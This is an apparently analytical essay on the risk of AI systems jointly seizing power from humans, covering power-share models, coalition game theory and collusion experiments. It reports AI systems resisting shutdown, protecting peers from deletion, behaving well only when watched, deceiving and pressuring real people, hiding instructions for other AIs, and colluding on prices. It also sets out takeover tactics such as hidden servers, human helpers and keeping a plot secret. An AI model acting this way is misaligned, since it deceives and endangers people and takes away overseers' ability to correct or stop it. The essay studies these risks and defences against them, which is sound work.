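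The share of AI power that joins the coalition, j, may rise in jumps because copies of one model may all make the same choice. Suppose that one model, running as thousands of copies, holds 70% of the power of all AI systems. If every copy joins, j goes from zero to 0.7 at once. If AI systems hold 60% of all power (a = 0.6), the coalition then has 42% of all power, which is too little in an open contest but enough with surprise. If ten unrelated models held equal shares, six of them would have to join to achieve the same result.

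The assumption that everyone outside the coalition resists favors the defenders. In many human coups, most of the army waits to see who wins. If a fifth of all power remained neutral, the coalition would need only 0.4 of the total, and at a = 0.6 the required j would fall to 0.67.

The model's main flaw is that it treats power as a single quantity. Control of a country's electricity grid may matter more than a much larger share of its economy, and no amount of legal skill can stop a missile. A small coalition in critical positions could therefore do better than the model predicts, and a large coalition of customer service systems could do much worse. The shares can also change during the attempt, for instance if escaped systems take over idle computers. The model is more useful for comparing changes than for predicting who would win.

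### What human allies add

Gaining a tenth of human power may not require many human collaborators, because a few people in the right places could contribute things that AI systems lack. They can do physical work, such as installing servers, repairing machines and carrying samples into a laboratory. They can legally sign a lease, hold office, command troops or own a company. They also have keys, passwords and the trust of their colleagues.

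Karnofsky's account relies heavily on such people. They might rent servers and buy land for what he calls an "AI headquarters", where AI systems can run safe from shutdown. Because the site would officially be human property, the authorities would find it hard to detect it and respond. AI systems might also use threats to gain the cooperation of a political leader or the head of a company that runs many AI systems.

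Payment is probably the simplest way to recruit people, because someone who rents out a warehouse or solders a circuit board doesn't need to know who it is for. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could give their helpers valuable inventions or instructions for making a lot of money. They could deceive people who would refuse to help if they knew the truth. Others might help out of conviction, if they believed that an AI victory might be fine, or even good, because AIs have rights too (one of the common objections Karnofsky answers). AI systems could also sincerely promise to treat their helpers better once they were in charge.

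In July 2026 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught AI agents trying to deceive and pressure real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise on simulated networks, run 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and the testers had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

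In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It could write the code but needed a human to approve it. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

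The agent also sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It hid instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. This matters for j because a hijacked system adds to a coalition's strength even if it has no reason of its own to join. One agent left public offers to work together and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

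In all of these cases, the agents were trying to solve the exercise, not to take power. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made them believe there was no permitted solution, but in some runs an agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI does not know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test, and it has found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Milli Chronicle (2026) reports milder cases in ordinary use, describing research on real interactions in which some agents tried to influence or pressure users.

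The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but AISI says that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance. An AI system can also ask far more people for help than a human recruiter can. If one person in a thousand agreed, 10,000 requests would produce ten helpers, but also thousands of people who might report the attempt.

### How much power AI systems hold in 2026

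There is no agreed way to measure a. Looking at how much work AI systems do gives quite a different impression from looking at what they are allowed to decide.

AI systems do a large and growing amount of work. In January 2026 Amodei cited an estimate by the testing organisation METR that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take people about four hours. By May METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Anthropic said in its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May.

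These figures show how much work AI systems do, but they are weak evidence of how much authority the systems have. An AI system can write most of a laboratory's code without deciding which model to train or release. Writing the code does, however, give it the opportunity to hide a flaw where nobody reads closely. Outside laboratories, users have also given agents live access to their affairs. Milli Chronicle reports that one system deleted and archived large numbers of emails without its user's consent, and that another, which had been told not to change some code, created a second process to change it.

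The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, to conduct offensive cyber operations with AI. This brings AI into sensitive security work, but humans run the operations. In the same month, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The order suggests that people still held formal authority over the most capable systems.

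All this suggests that a is well below one third in 2026, so even a united coalition with the advantage of surprise would lose in the model. This is a rough judgement, and a could rise without anyone deciding to raise it. An official who approves everything an AI system recommends has in effect handed over the decision, even though the records still show a human in charge.

### Amodei's warning about a swarm

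Amodei thinks part of this margin could disappear quickly. On 12 September 2026 he called in an essay for the AI industry to slow down (*Los Angeles Times*, *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down*, 2026). The essay was partly a response to an incident in July, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei argued that a more capable group with similar misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, by building a botnet that defenders could not remove (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow as AI became more powerful.

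A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that an attacker controls remotely. Criminals build large ones without advanced AI. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) reports that in March 2026 American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. Early versions of Mirai, a botnet from about ten years earlier, spread by trying just 64 common username and password combinations.

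Security experts interviewed for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) disagreed about the warning. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage, because agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considered a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, since it consists of many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm far-fetched and complained that such predictions leave out the steps between concept and reality.

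Dhamani's question matters most for a coalition takeover. Losing hundreds of billions of dollars would be enormously damaging, but that is less than 1% of the world's annual economic output, and humans would still have armies, governments and the ability to disconnect machines. A swarm like the one Amodei describes would therefore fall well short of a decisive advantage, though it could still be a dangerous part of a larger attempt. If it disrupted communications while other AI systems controlled weapons or factories, it would provide the surprise that matters so much in the model, and defenders would find it harder to tell which of their own systems they could trust.

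### Power plants, chip factories and people

AI systems need people to produce the chips and electricity they run on. A coalition that turned on humans might therefore lose even after a successful first strike, because its power plants would run out of fuel and it could not replace its broken chips.

AI attacks are easier to stop in 2026 because they depend on computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that a traditional botnet costs little to keep going once it has hijacked its devices, whereas a swarm of AI agents constantly needs models and computing power. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can monitor it and cut it off, and if it uses an open-source model, someone has to pay for the computers. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Attackers could not escape this constraint by hijacking cameras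 and routers, which are far too weak to run a large model. AISI was able to stop all of its evaluation runs within an hour of its security alert because the agents were running on its own machines, but some of their unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

Humans can shut down AI systems only if they know which computers to switch off and are willing to do it. Karnofsky accepts that humans could shut down most AI systems that revolted openly while their servers were in a few known places. He therefore expects the systems to prepare first. They might use a company's servers for their own purposes while appearing to do profitable work, or rent other servers through human allies. Later they might have enough weapons and allies to make attacking their headquarters seem too risky, just as attacking many small countries would be. By then, switching off AI systems everywhere could also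 stop hospitals, banks and food deliveries, so each government would have reason to hesitate.

Some American legislators do not take the ability to switch AI off for granted. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, which Zvi Mowshowitz covered in *AI #179 Part 2*. Lieu called the bill urgent and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of an AI model escaping its guardrails. Such a law would help against systems on known servers, but it would do little about copies that someone was hiding or servers in a country that was protecting them.

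Chips and power plants would be a longer-term problem for the coalition. Existing chips can run for years, so the coalition would not need new ones to win a conflict that lasted weeks. To stay in power, it would need mines, factories, transport and thousands of specialists. Human rulers have also always depended on other people's work, and have obtained it through wages, fear and control of the food supply. A coalition could do the same, particularly if it had taken over existing governments and companies whose employees kept going to work.

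The objection is strongest against a sudden, open revolt by AI systems that have neither human allies nor robots able to do physical work. Such a revolt could cause terrible damage and still collapse. A coalition with human allies could last much longer, but it would have to keep its human workers alive and cooperative, and they could strike, sabotage equipment or help its enemies. Humans would lose this last source of leverage once machines could build and repair power plants, chip factories and other machines.

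## Would AI systems join forces or oppose one another?

The combined power of AI systems matters only if enough of them join the coalition. In the model of power shares, AI systems that hold 60% of all power still lose an open contest if those taking part hold less than about 83% of that power. People who expect nearly all the systems to join therefore see them as a single opponent to humans, while those who expect few to join see them as checking each other, much as rival companies and states do.

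### Similar motives

The simplest reason to expect AI systems to form a coalition is that they may want the same thing from the start. Even systems from different companies could have correlated motives.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether models share flaws. Ten models hold equal shares of AI power, a takeover needs six of them, and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least six models are misaligned is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten have the same flaw or none has it, that chance is 1 in 10.

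However, if the ten models are independent, the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 65%, compared with 10% if they are either all aligned or all misaligned. Diversity makes a coalition much less likely but makes it much more likely that one system will rebel alone, so it is worthwhile only while no single system could win by itself.

Similar motives also don't guarantee common interests, as Carlsmith's comparison with selfish clones illustrates. But copies have an unusual advantage because they may be able to coordinate without talking. If a copy knows that the others reason exactly as it does, it can expect them to reach the same decision, so it can choose as if it were choosing for all of them.

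Training may encourage cooperation more directly, because companies want agents that share information and keep agreements. In a comment on Barten's *What failure looks like is not an existential risk*, a reader argued that AI systems would mostly want to coordinate, since coordination works during training and training reinforces what works. The reader could imagine profitable trades even between an American advertising AI and a Chinese military AI. But AI systems also learn to cooperate with humans, so a habit of cooperating is weak evidence that they would want to plot against humans, even though it would make a plot easier to carry out.

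### Dividing the spoils

Systems with different goals could still gain from acting together. Two systems might each value control of the future at 1 and anything else at 0, and both expect humans to switch them off eventually. Overthrowing humans and tossing a coin for control would then be worth 0.5 to each. They could also divide control between them. The gain disappears only if their goals are so opposed that each would rather lose to humans than see the other win.

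The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rivals can usually gain from bargaining. Suppose two equally strong sides could fight over a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. Fearon argued that wars happen anyway because each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to misrepresent, because neither may be able to trust the other to keep the bargain, or because the prize is hard to divide.

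AI systems might handle some of the problems of forming a coalition well. They could demonstrate their abilities to each other in tests, and outer space is easy to divide. Trust is harder, because a partner that grows faster after the victory can take its allies' share. Two allies with different goals may therefore expect to fight eventually, which gives each a reason not to commit fully to the alliance.

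Fearon's reasoning applies just as well to a bargain between AI systems and humans, since both would avoid the losses of a war. To explain why AI systems would leave humans out of the bargain, one needs a reason why they could trust each other more than they could trust people.

### Promises that another system can check

One possible reason for AI systems to join forces is that they might be able to read each other's code. The standard illustration uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

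Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. If both submit a program with the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", both get 3. If one player submits a different program instead, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even though they play only once and no court enforces the deal. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004. One extra space in either program would end the cooperation, and later researchers designed programs that instead search for a proof that the other will cooperate.

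Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) claims that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humanity, partly because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He concludes that playing AI systems off against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code.

In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI, which checks the designs for danger, secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. The checker verifies this commitment and approves the design. In a simpler version, the design contains a hidden superintelligence that the designer built to divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker can see it, but humans cannot.

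The example shows how two systems could trust each other without any way to punish a traitor, but it requires a lot from both. A modern AI system consists of billions of numbers that even its developers only partly understand, so another system could have the complete file and still not know what it would do after a victory. The inspecting system would also have to know that the code it checked would be the code running by then. Any technique for reading another system's intentions would also be very valuable to developers, who already have the files and might use it to find misaligned systems first, provided they could trust whatever system carried out the inspection.

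Yudkowsky's claim is about AI systems far more capable than humans. He accepts that fairly weak systems could fail to cooperate, but doubts that they could protect the world from the stronger ones that would soon follow. His argument gives little reason to expect perfect trust within a coalition of systems at roughly human level.

### Different employers, different interests

Barten replied to the reader who expected trades between AI systems. He agreed that the systems could coordinate, and might well do it better than humans, but he doubted that they would have enough interests in common. In his view, people will use AI systems for purposes as varied as their own, and an AI that seeks influence has no reason to help another gain it unless it also benefits. He expected that if some systems attempted a takeover, many AI-led teams and all human-led ones would resist, because they would prefer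 the status quo to whatever the rebels wanted.

This argument holds if most AI systems do roughly what their users want. But a misaligned system that expects its developers to retrain it has much less to lose from a revolution. Systems with different employers may also share the same goals, since an American advertiser and a Chinese ministry could both run copies of one openly available model.

The economist Robin Hanson finds it believable that AI systems will become powerful, but not that they will naturally form a coalition against humans. People build these systems, and each one starts out serving a particular person or firm in human society. Hanson has also long argued that it matters more whether machines live under the same law as humans than whether they share human values. If AI systems rely on law to protect their property from each other, robbing humans would weaken a legal system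 they need themselves.

History partly supports him, because conflicts often don't follow the most obvious dividing line. The British and French trading companies in eighteenth-century India fought each other and allied with Indian rulers. At Plassey in 1757, the British defeated the ruler of Bengal after one of his own commanders, Mir Jafar, agreed to hold back his troops. But the rivalry between the Europeans did not save the Indian rulers. The British company put Mir Jafar on the throne, removed him three years later and went on to conquer much of the subcontinent.

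Law also offers only partial protection. Slave-owning societies had reliable contracts and secure property among free people while denying both to slaves. AI systems could likewise uphold contracts and property rights among themselves while denying them to humans, and the two groups would be easy to tell apart.

### Designing against collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks whether AI systems collude depends largely on how people arrange them. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts a chapter of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, compares conditions that help collusion with conditions that disrupt it.

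| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems the plot needs | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The others can carry on | The plot fails |
| Histories and objectives | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information passes through a few controlled channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe |
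| Knowledge of the situation | Shared by all | Incomplete and uneven |

Drexler argues that good engineering tends to make collusion harder. In his design, several AI systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find flaws in them. Humans choose a plan, specialised agents carry out its steps, and other systems monitor the work. Any one of the critics could expose a deception. Because the models stay fixed from one problem to the next and keep no memory of earlier ones, they can't reward one another for past help. Drexler concludes that people could use even superintelligent systems safely without trusting any of them individually.

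Copies of one model are a difficult case because they have no differences in background to exploit. Drexler would treat their answers as coming from a single source. He would also deny them a shared clock to make simultaneous action harder, and rerun their work from saved checkpoints to see how they behave when circumstances change.

Having many AI systems is less reassuring than the table suggests. Autocrats often keep their inner circle small because a rebel can more easily gather enough followers for a coup in a larger one. A plot that needs every one of its many participants is fragile, but one that needs only six systems out of ten can go ahead even if four refuse, unless one of those four warns somebody.

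Drexler claims that safe arrangements exist, so one arrangement that fails does not refute him. But the risk of a coalition takeover depends on which arrangements companies and armies will actually use. Many agents in 2026 have internet access and work alongside copies of themselves. In AISI's hacking exercise, agents found and used what an earlier agent had left for them, which a system of controlled channels is meant to prevent. Such a system is also much easier to enforce inside one laboratory than across an economy in which thousands of firms connect their agents to each other.

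Drexler would use such restricted systems to plan and build strong physical defences before anyone has more dangerous AI, so that any plotting by later systems would have limited effect. This plan answers Yudkowsky's doubt about weak systems only if careful developers finish the defences before careless ones build powerful agents with goals of their own.

### The decision to join as a game

A particular AI system's best choice depends on what it expects from the others, so neither side's arguments settle what it would do. A simple game with illustrative numbers makes this clearer. In the game, the system is misaligned and cares only about its own payoff.

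A system that joins a successful takeover gains 10, and one that joins a failed takeover loses 10. Staying out pays R. If p is the chance that enough others join, the expected payoff from joining is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Joining is better than staying out if this exceeds R, which means that

p > (10 + R) / 20

| What staying out means for the system | R | Joining pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
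| Humans will probably retrain it or switch it off | −8 | 0.10 |
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0.50 |
| Humans pay it for reporting the plot | 5 | 0.75 |

Suppose a successful revolt would be as good for an AI system as a failed one would be bad. A system with nothing to gain or lose by staying out would then join only if the revolt had a better than even chance of success. A reward for reporting the plot, worth half as much to the system as success, would raise that threshold to three in four. A system that expects to be retrained if it stays out, and minds this almost as much as a failed revolt, would join with a chance of success just above one in ten. How humans treat misaligned systems that have not rebelled may therefore matter as much as how they punish rebels.

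The game has two stable outcomes, and in both of them the systems' expectations prove correct. If every system expects the others to stay out, p is close to 0 and they all stay out. If every system expects the others to join, p is close to 1 and they all join. The systems have the same goals and abilities in both cases, so years of good behaviour could mean that AI systems are content, or only that each one expects the others to stay out.

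A coalition can also change the payoffs. Humans can deliver the reward of 5 only if they are still in charge, and the victors might punish systems that stayed out by taking 5 from each. The expected payoff from staying out is then 5(1 − p) − 5p, and joining becomes worthwhile at p = 0.5 instead of 0.75. In this case, the threat of punishment and the risk that humans cannot deliver the reward together cancel the reward's entire effect.

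### When one system moves first

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith considers how one agent's open attempt to seize power could draw in others that had no agreement with it. The attempt might cause enough disruption to make further attempts easier. Other agents might join for a share of the gains if it succeeds. They might also worry about being worse off if humans caught and corrected the first agent.

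In the game, a visible first move raises p, the estimated chance of success. If every system puts p at 0.3 and the threshold for joining is 0.5, none joins. If one system then takes over several large data centres and the others raise their estimate to 0.6, joining becomes their better option. With a threshold of 0.75, they would still stay out. Once some systems join, p rises further for the rest.

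Small differences between systems can determine how far a revolt spreads. Suppose ten equally strong systems each estimate the chance of success as the share of systems already in revolt. One will rebel alone, and the others will join when that share reaches 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The lone rebel brings the share to 0.1, which brings in the next system, and eventually all ten have joined. Now suppose humans make staying out more valuable to the system that would have joined at 0.1, enough to raise its threshold to 0.2. No system will then join the lone rebel, and the revolt stops there. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain why one crowd may riot while a nearly identical one does not.

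The average loyalty of AI systems is therefore a poor guide to the danger. A few very dissatisfied systems could start a chain of defections that the others would never have started, so improving the prospects of those few may do more good than slightly improving the prospects of all.

A visible first move also warns humans. If humans stop it quickly, every other system has reason to lower its estimate of p. But the human response could still make things worse. If humans announced that they would retrain every AI system similar to the one that moved first, R would fall sharply for similar systems that had stayed out, and some of these might decide to act before they were retrained.

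### Keeping the plot secret

AI systems planning a surprise joint attack have to find out which others would join, and each approach risks exposure. If a plotter approaches 20 systems that decide independently, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the plot has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of staying secret. If the 20 are copies that all make the same decision, the chance is 95%.

| Systems approached | Separate decisions | Chance that nobody reports the plot |
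|---|---|---|
| 20 copies of one model | 1 | 95% |
| 20 systems, five copies each of four models | 4 | 81% |
| 20 independent systems | 20 | 36% |
| 100 independent systems | 100 | 0.6% |

The number of separate decisions matters much more than the number of systems. A company that runs 20 copies of one model to watch each other adds very few separate decisions.

The figures could be too low or too high. A careful plotter would begin with the systems most likely to agree, which lowers the chance of being reported at each step. It may not have to approach other systems at all if they can work out what it intends. But copies in different jobs see different information and could reach different decisions. A system that receives an offer also can't easily tell whether it comes from a real plotter or from humans testing it, which makes accepting riskier and reporting safer.

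A report only helps if people believe it. Suppose a real plot exists in 1% of cases and at least one system reports it 64% of the time, as in the example with 20 independent systems, while false reports occur in 5% of the cases without a plot. Only about 11% of the cases with a report would involve a real plot. Paying for reports would probably increase the number of false ones, and a misaligned system could use an accusation to have humans remove a loyal rival. Before acting on a report, humans would need evidence they could check, such as a record of secret messages.

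### Why not side with humans?

A misaligned system that receives an offer from other AI systems could report it to humans and ask them for a better deal. In AI 2027, for instance, DeepCent-2 could have exposed Agent-5 instead of making a pact with it. If even one member of each potential coalition did this, coalitions would rarely succeed.

Humans have advantages as partners. They can offer contracts under a legal system they already use and have reasons to preserve, whereas an AI plotting a takeover plans to break the law and deceive its current partners, which makes its promises less credible. Revolutionaries have often turned on each other after a victory. A deal also doesn't require the agreement of all humanity, since one company or government could fund it. Some systems might be easy to satisfy, because a system that gains little from each additional star could prefer a safe, modest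 share to a gamble on half the universe.

These advantages shrink if the system wants as much as possible. Humans are unlikely to offer a large part of all future resources, and if they did, the deal would be a serious loss for humanity. They might also fail to make an offer that was clearly in their interest, just as they neglect other precautions. AI systems can make mistakes in negotiations too, but developers will keep making the systems more capable.

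If two AI factions accuse each other of misalignment and each proposes a technical solution, people may be unable to tell which proposal would leave them in charge. But some evidence would be easy to understand, such as proof that a system tried to copy itself out of a laboratory, so a careful coalition would choose a plan that leaves little evidence of this kind.

Members of a coalition could do more than promise to cooperate. They could agree that each would keep enough weapons or computing power to punish any member that broke the agreement. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 do something similar when they let Consensus-1 replace them on both sides at the same rate. Humans could in principle offer an AI partner similar security, but few governments would give a misaligned system the means to hurt them.

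The best time for humans to make a deal with misaligned AI systems is probably early, when such systems exist but would be likely to lose if they tried to take over. A system in that position may expect its developers to replace it with a model that has different goals, so it can't count on a later takeover to achieve its own. It could therefore find a small, guaranteed reward attractive. As AI systems grow stronger, they become more likely to win, and human promises become less valuable to them because humans may no longer be able to keep those promises.

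### Legal rights as a standing offer

Humans could also improve the position of AI systems in general, before any plot exists. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law pushes humans and advanced AI systems into a prisoner's dilemma. AI systems are property, and their owners will want to switch off or retrain even a partly misaligned one, because a system that shares 80% of its owner's goals is worth more to the owner than one that shares 40%. This gives the system reason to resist, which gives humans reason to respond more forcefully. In their model, each side does best by trying to disempower or destroy the other, although both would be better off at peace.

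Threatening punishment does little to change this, since an AI system that already expects its owner to switch it off has little more to fear. In the joining game, R is already close to the loss from a failed revolt.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. Humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI capabilities improved, and they would lose roughly what AI systems gained from it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. These rights would allow many small exchanges, such as computing time for a cancer treatment. No court could enforce a contract between the two sides not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But each small trade would benefit both sides, and the expected value of all future trades would give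 them a reason to remain at peace.

This requires humans to have something to sell for a long time. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because the stronger side gains by concentrating on what it does best. The principle shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking the other side's land, power plants and computers, which a much stronger party might prefer.

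Their model also treats humans and AI systems as two players, whereas in a coalition takeover each system decides for itself whether to join. That difference could make the proposal more useful, because a system with property and steady trading partners has something to lose by joining a plot. But it could also use that property to pay for servers, human helpers and bribes. Rights would thus raise the threshold for joining, but might also raise a, the share of power that AI systems hold. Salib and Goldstein say these rights are no panacea, and they examine legal duties for AI systems as a further safeguard.

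### A coalition with one leader

Having one AI lead the coalition would solve several practical problems. If every pair of systems had to reach its own agreement, a coalition of 20 would need 190 agreements, but only 19 if each member agreed with the leader. The leader could choose the plan and when to act, which would remove much of the uncertainty about what other members will do. It could also settle disputes over how to divide the gains, and keep members from learning who the others are so that an informer couldn't name many of them.

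The informer could still name the leader, and everyone else depends on the leader. Humans who captured or isolated the leader could stop the whole attempt, or send false orders in its name. A group without a leader is less vulnerable to this, though it is harder to organise.

Members would have reason to fear their leader as well. The leader would know the whole plan and probably control the most important resources, so it might be able to dispose of the others once they had defeated humans. Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus divided the Roman world in 43 BC, but Octavian pushed Lepidus aside in 36 BC and became sole ruler after defeating Antony in 31 BC. An AI system that foresaw such a betrayal might refuse to join, or insist on keeping forces that the leader didn't control. The more forces the members kept, the more easily humans could offer one of them a separate peace.

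## What experiments show about AI systems acting together

A coalition takeover requires AI systems that have compatible motives, can coordinate and are willing to act against humans. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions one at a time, using language models as agents in simulated markets, offices and computer networks. None of the agents had a realistic chance to seize power, so the results can only support or weaken individual steps in the arguments about coalitions.

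*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures in groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, defines miscoordination as cooperating badly despite a shared goal, conflict as competing in harmful ways when goals differ but overlap, and collusion as cooperating in a way that people don't want. Collusion may be hard to notice if models can hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. A coalition takeover would be an extreme case of collusion, and miscoordination or conflict among the members could prevent it.

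### High prices without an agreement

Collusion is easiest to measure in markets, because economists can predict what firms would charge if they competed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for two rival firms over 300 rounds. Before each round, each agent received both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and neither was told that its rival was a computer.

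If a unit costs 1 to make in this market, two competing firms that consider only the current round will each charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn about 50% more than the two would earn together when competing. Neither competing firm can count on the other to keep to the higher price, because each could earn more in the short run by undercutting the other.

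Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. The first set repeatedly told the agent not to do anything that undermined profit, while the second mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Although the difference in wording would seem minor to most managers, the first set led to much higher prices, with total profits close to those of a monopolist.

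The agents' notes suggest that they avoided undercutting each other partly to prevent price wars. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such warnings affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran the market from there. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own over several rounds, and a price rise with rises. Economists expect a cartel without a contract to survive this way, because fear of retaliation stops each firm from cutting prices for a quick gain.

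Fish and colleagues report that their result also holds with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and when the two firms use different pricing algorithms. Other experiments have produced similar results. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms decide how much of several products to make, and the agents divide the products among themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests with groups of three to eight agents. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

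These experiments are good evidence that AI systems can coordinate without talking. However, agents in a market have hundreds of rounds to learn what a rival will do, and they can see every price. Drexler lists repeated, visible decisions among the conditions that make collusion easier, and AI systems attempting a takeover would have neither the repetition nor the visibility. The experiments also provide little evidence about motives, because each agent was following instructions to make money for its own firm, and the firms' owners would have been pleased with the result. Human managers often keep prices high for the same reasons.

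### Protecting other models from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study led by Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, comes closer to testing whether AI models are willing to act against humans. Her team gave models routine jobs at a fictional company, such as grading another model's work or clearing files from a server. If the model did its job properly, the company would shut down the other model or delete its files. Nobody asked the model to prevent this. It only learned, for instance from a company document, how well the two had worked together.

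All eight models tested sometimes protected another model by inflating its grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism, copying its files to another server, or behaving properly only when they thought someone was watching. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was usually more open, refusing the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. Models also protected uncooperative peers, though less often.

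Some models also acted to preserve themselves more often when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with another model and in 1% when it was alone.

Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models do this. They may be playing a role, copying patterns in human writing, or overgeneralizing what they learned about avoiding harm. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers also suggested it might be "something resembling AI solidarity". Solidarity would be the most worrying explanation when assessing the risk of a coalition takeover, but a later replication counts against it. Independent researchers replaced the other model with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and kept everything else the same. Across four models, they found no significant difference between protecting an AI colleague and protecting a human one.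 A model that protects any colleague, AI or human, is still disobeying its instructions, but it isn't siding with AI systems against humans.

The replication also gives reason to be cautious about the exact figures. It confirmed that models are more protective of colleagues they have worked well with, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it ran that model again. In one family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, larger models were generally less protective, though the decline wasn't steady.

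The scenario may also have influenced the results. Google DeepMind found that earlier cases of models blackmailing people to avoid shutdown depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of a goal. Song says her prompts contained no such language. But they did draw attention to the relationship between the two models, and the fictional company was called OpenBrain, like the one in AI 2027. A model trained on that story might have recognised the role it was given.

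Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the centre behind the study, describes peer-preservation as a label for behaviour that implies nothing about consciousness or real intentions. The behaviour still matters because a plot is easier to keep secret if AI monitors tend not to report other systems. A monitor that hides another model's poor work to save it from deletion might be less likely to report that model for plotting, especially if deletion would follow. However, the experiment doesn't test this, and poor grades are much less serious than an attack on humans. It also involves no coordination, since the protected model does nothing in return and may have no information about the threat to it.

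### Teams that lose sight of their rules

AI systems could also harm people together without any loyalty to each other. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy advised a client on problems such as increasing a regional bank's profits. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which American federal agencies had acted against companies for harming the public. In two other tasks, a team wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

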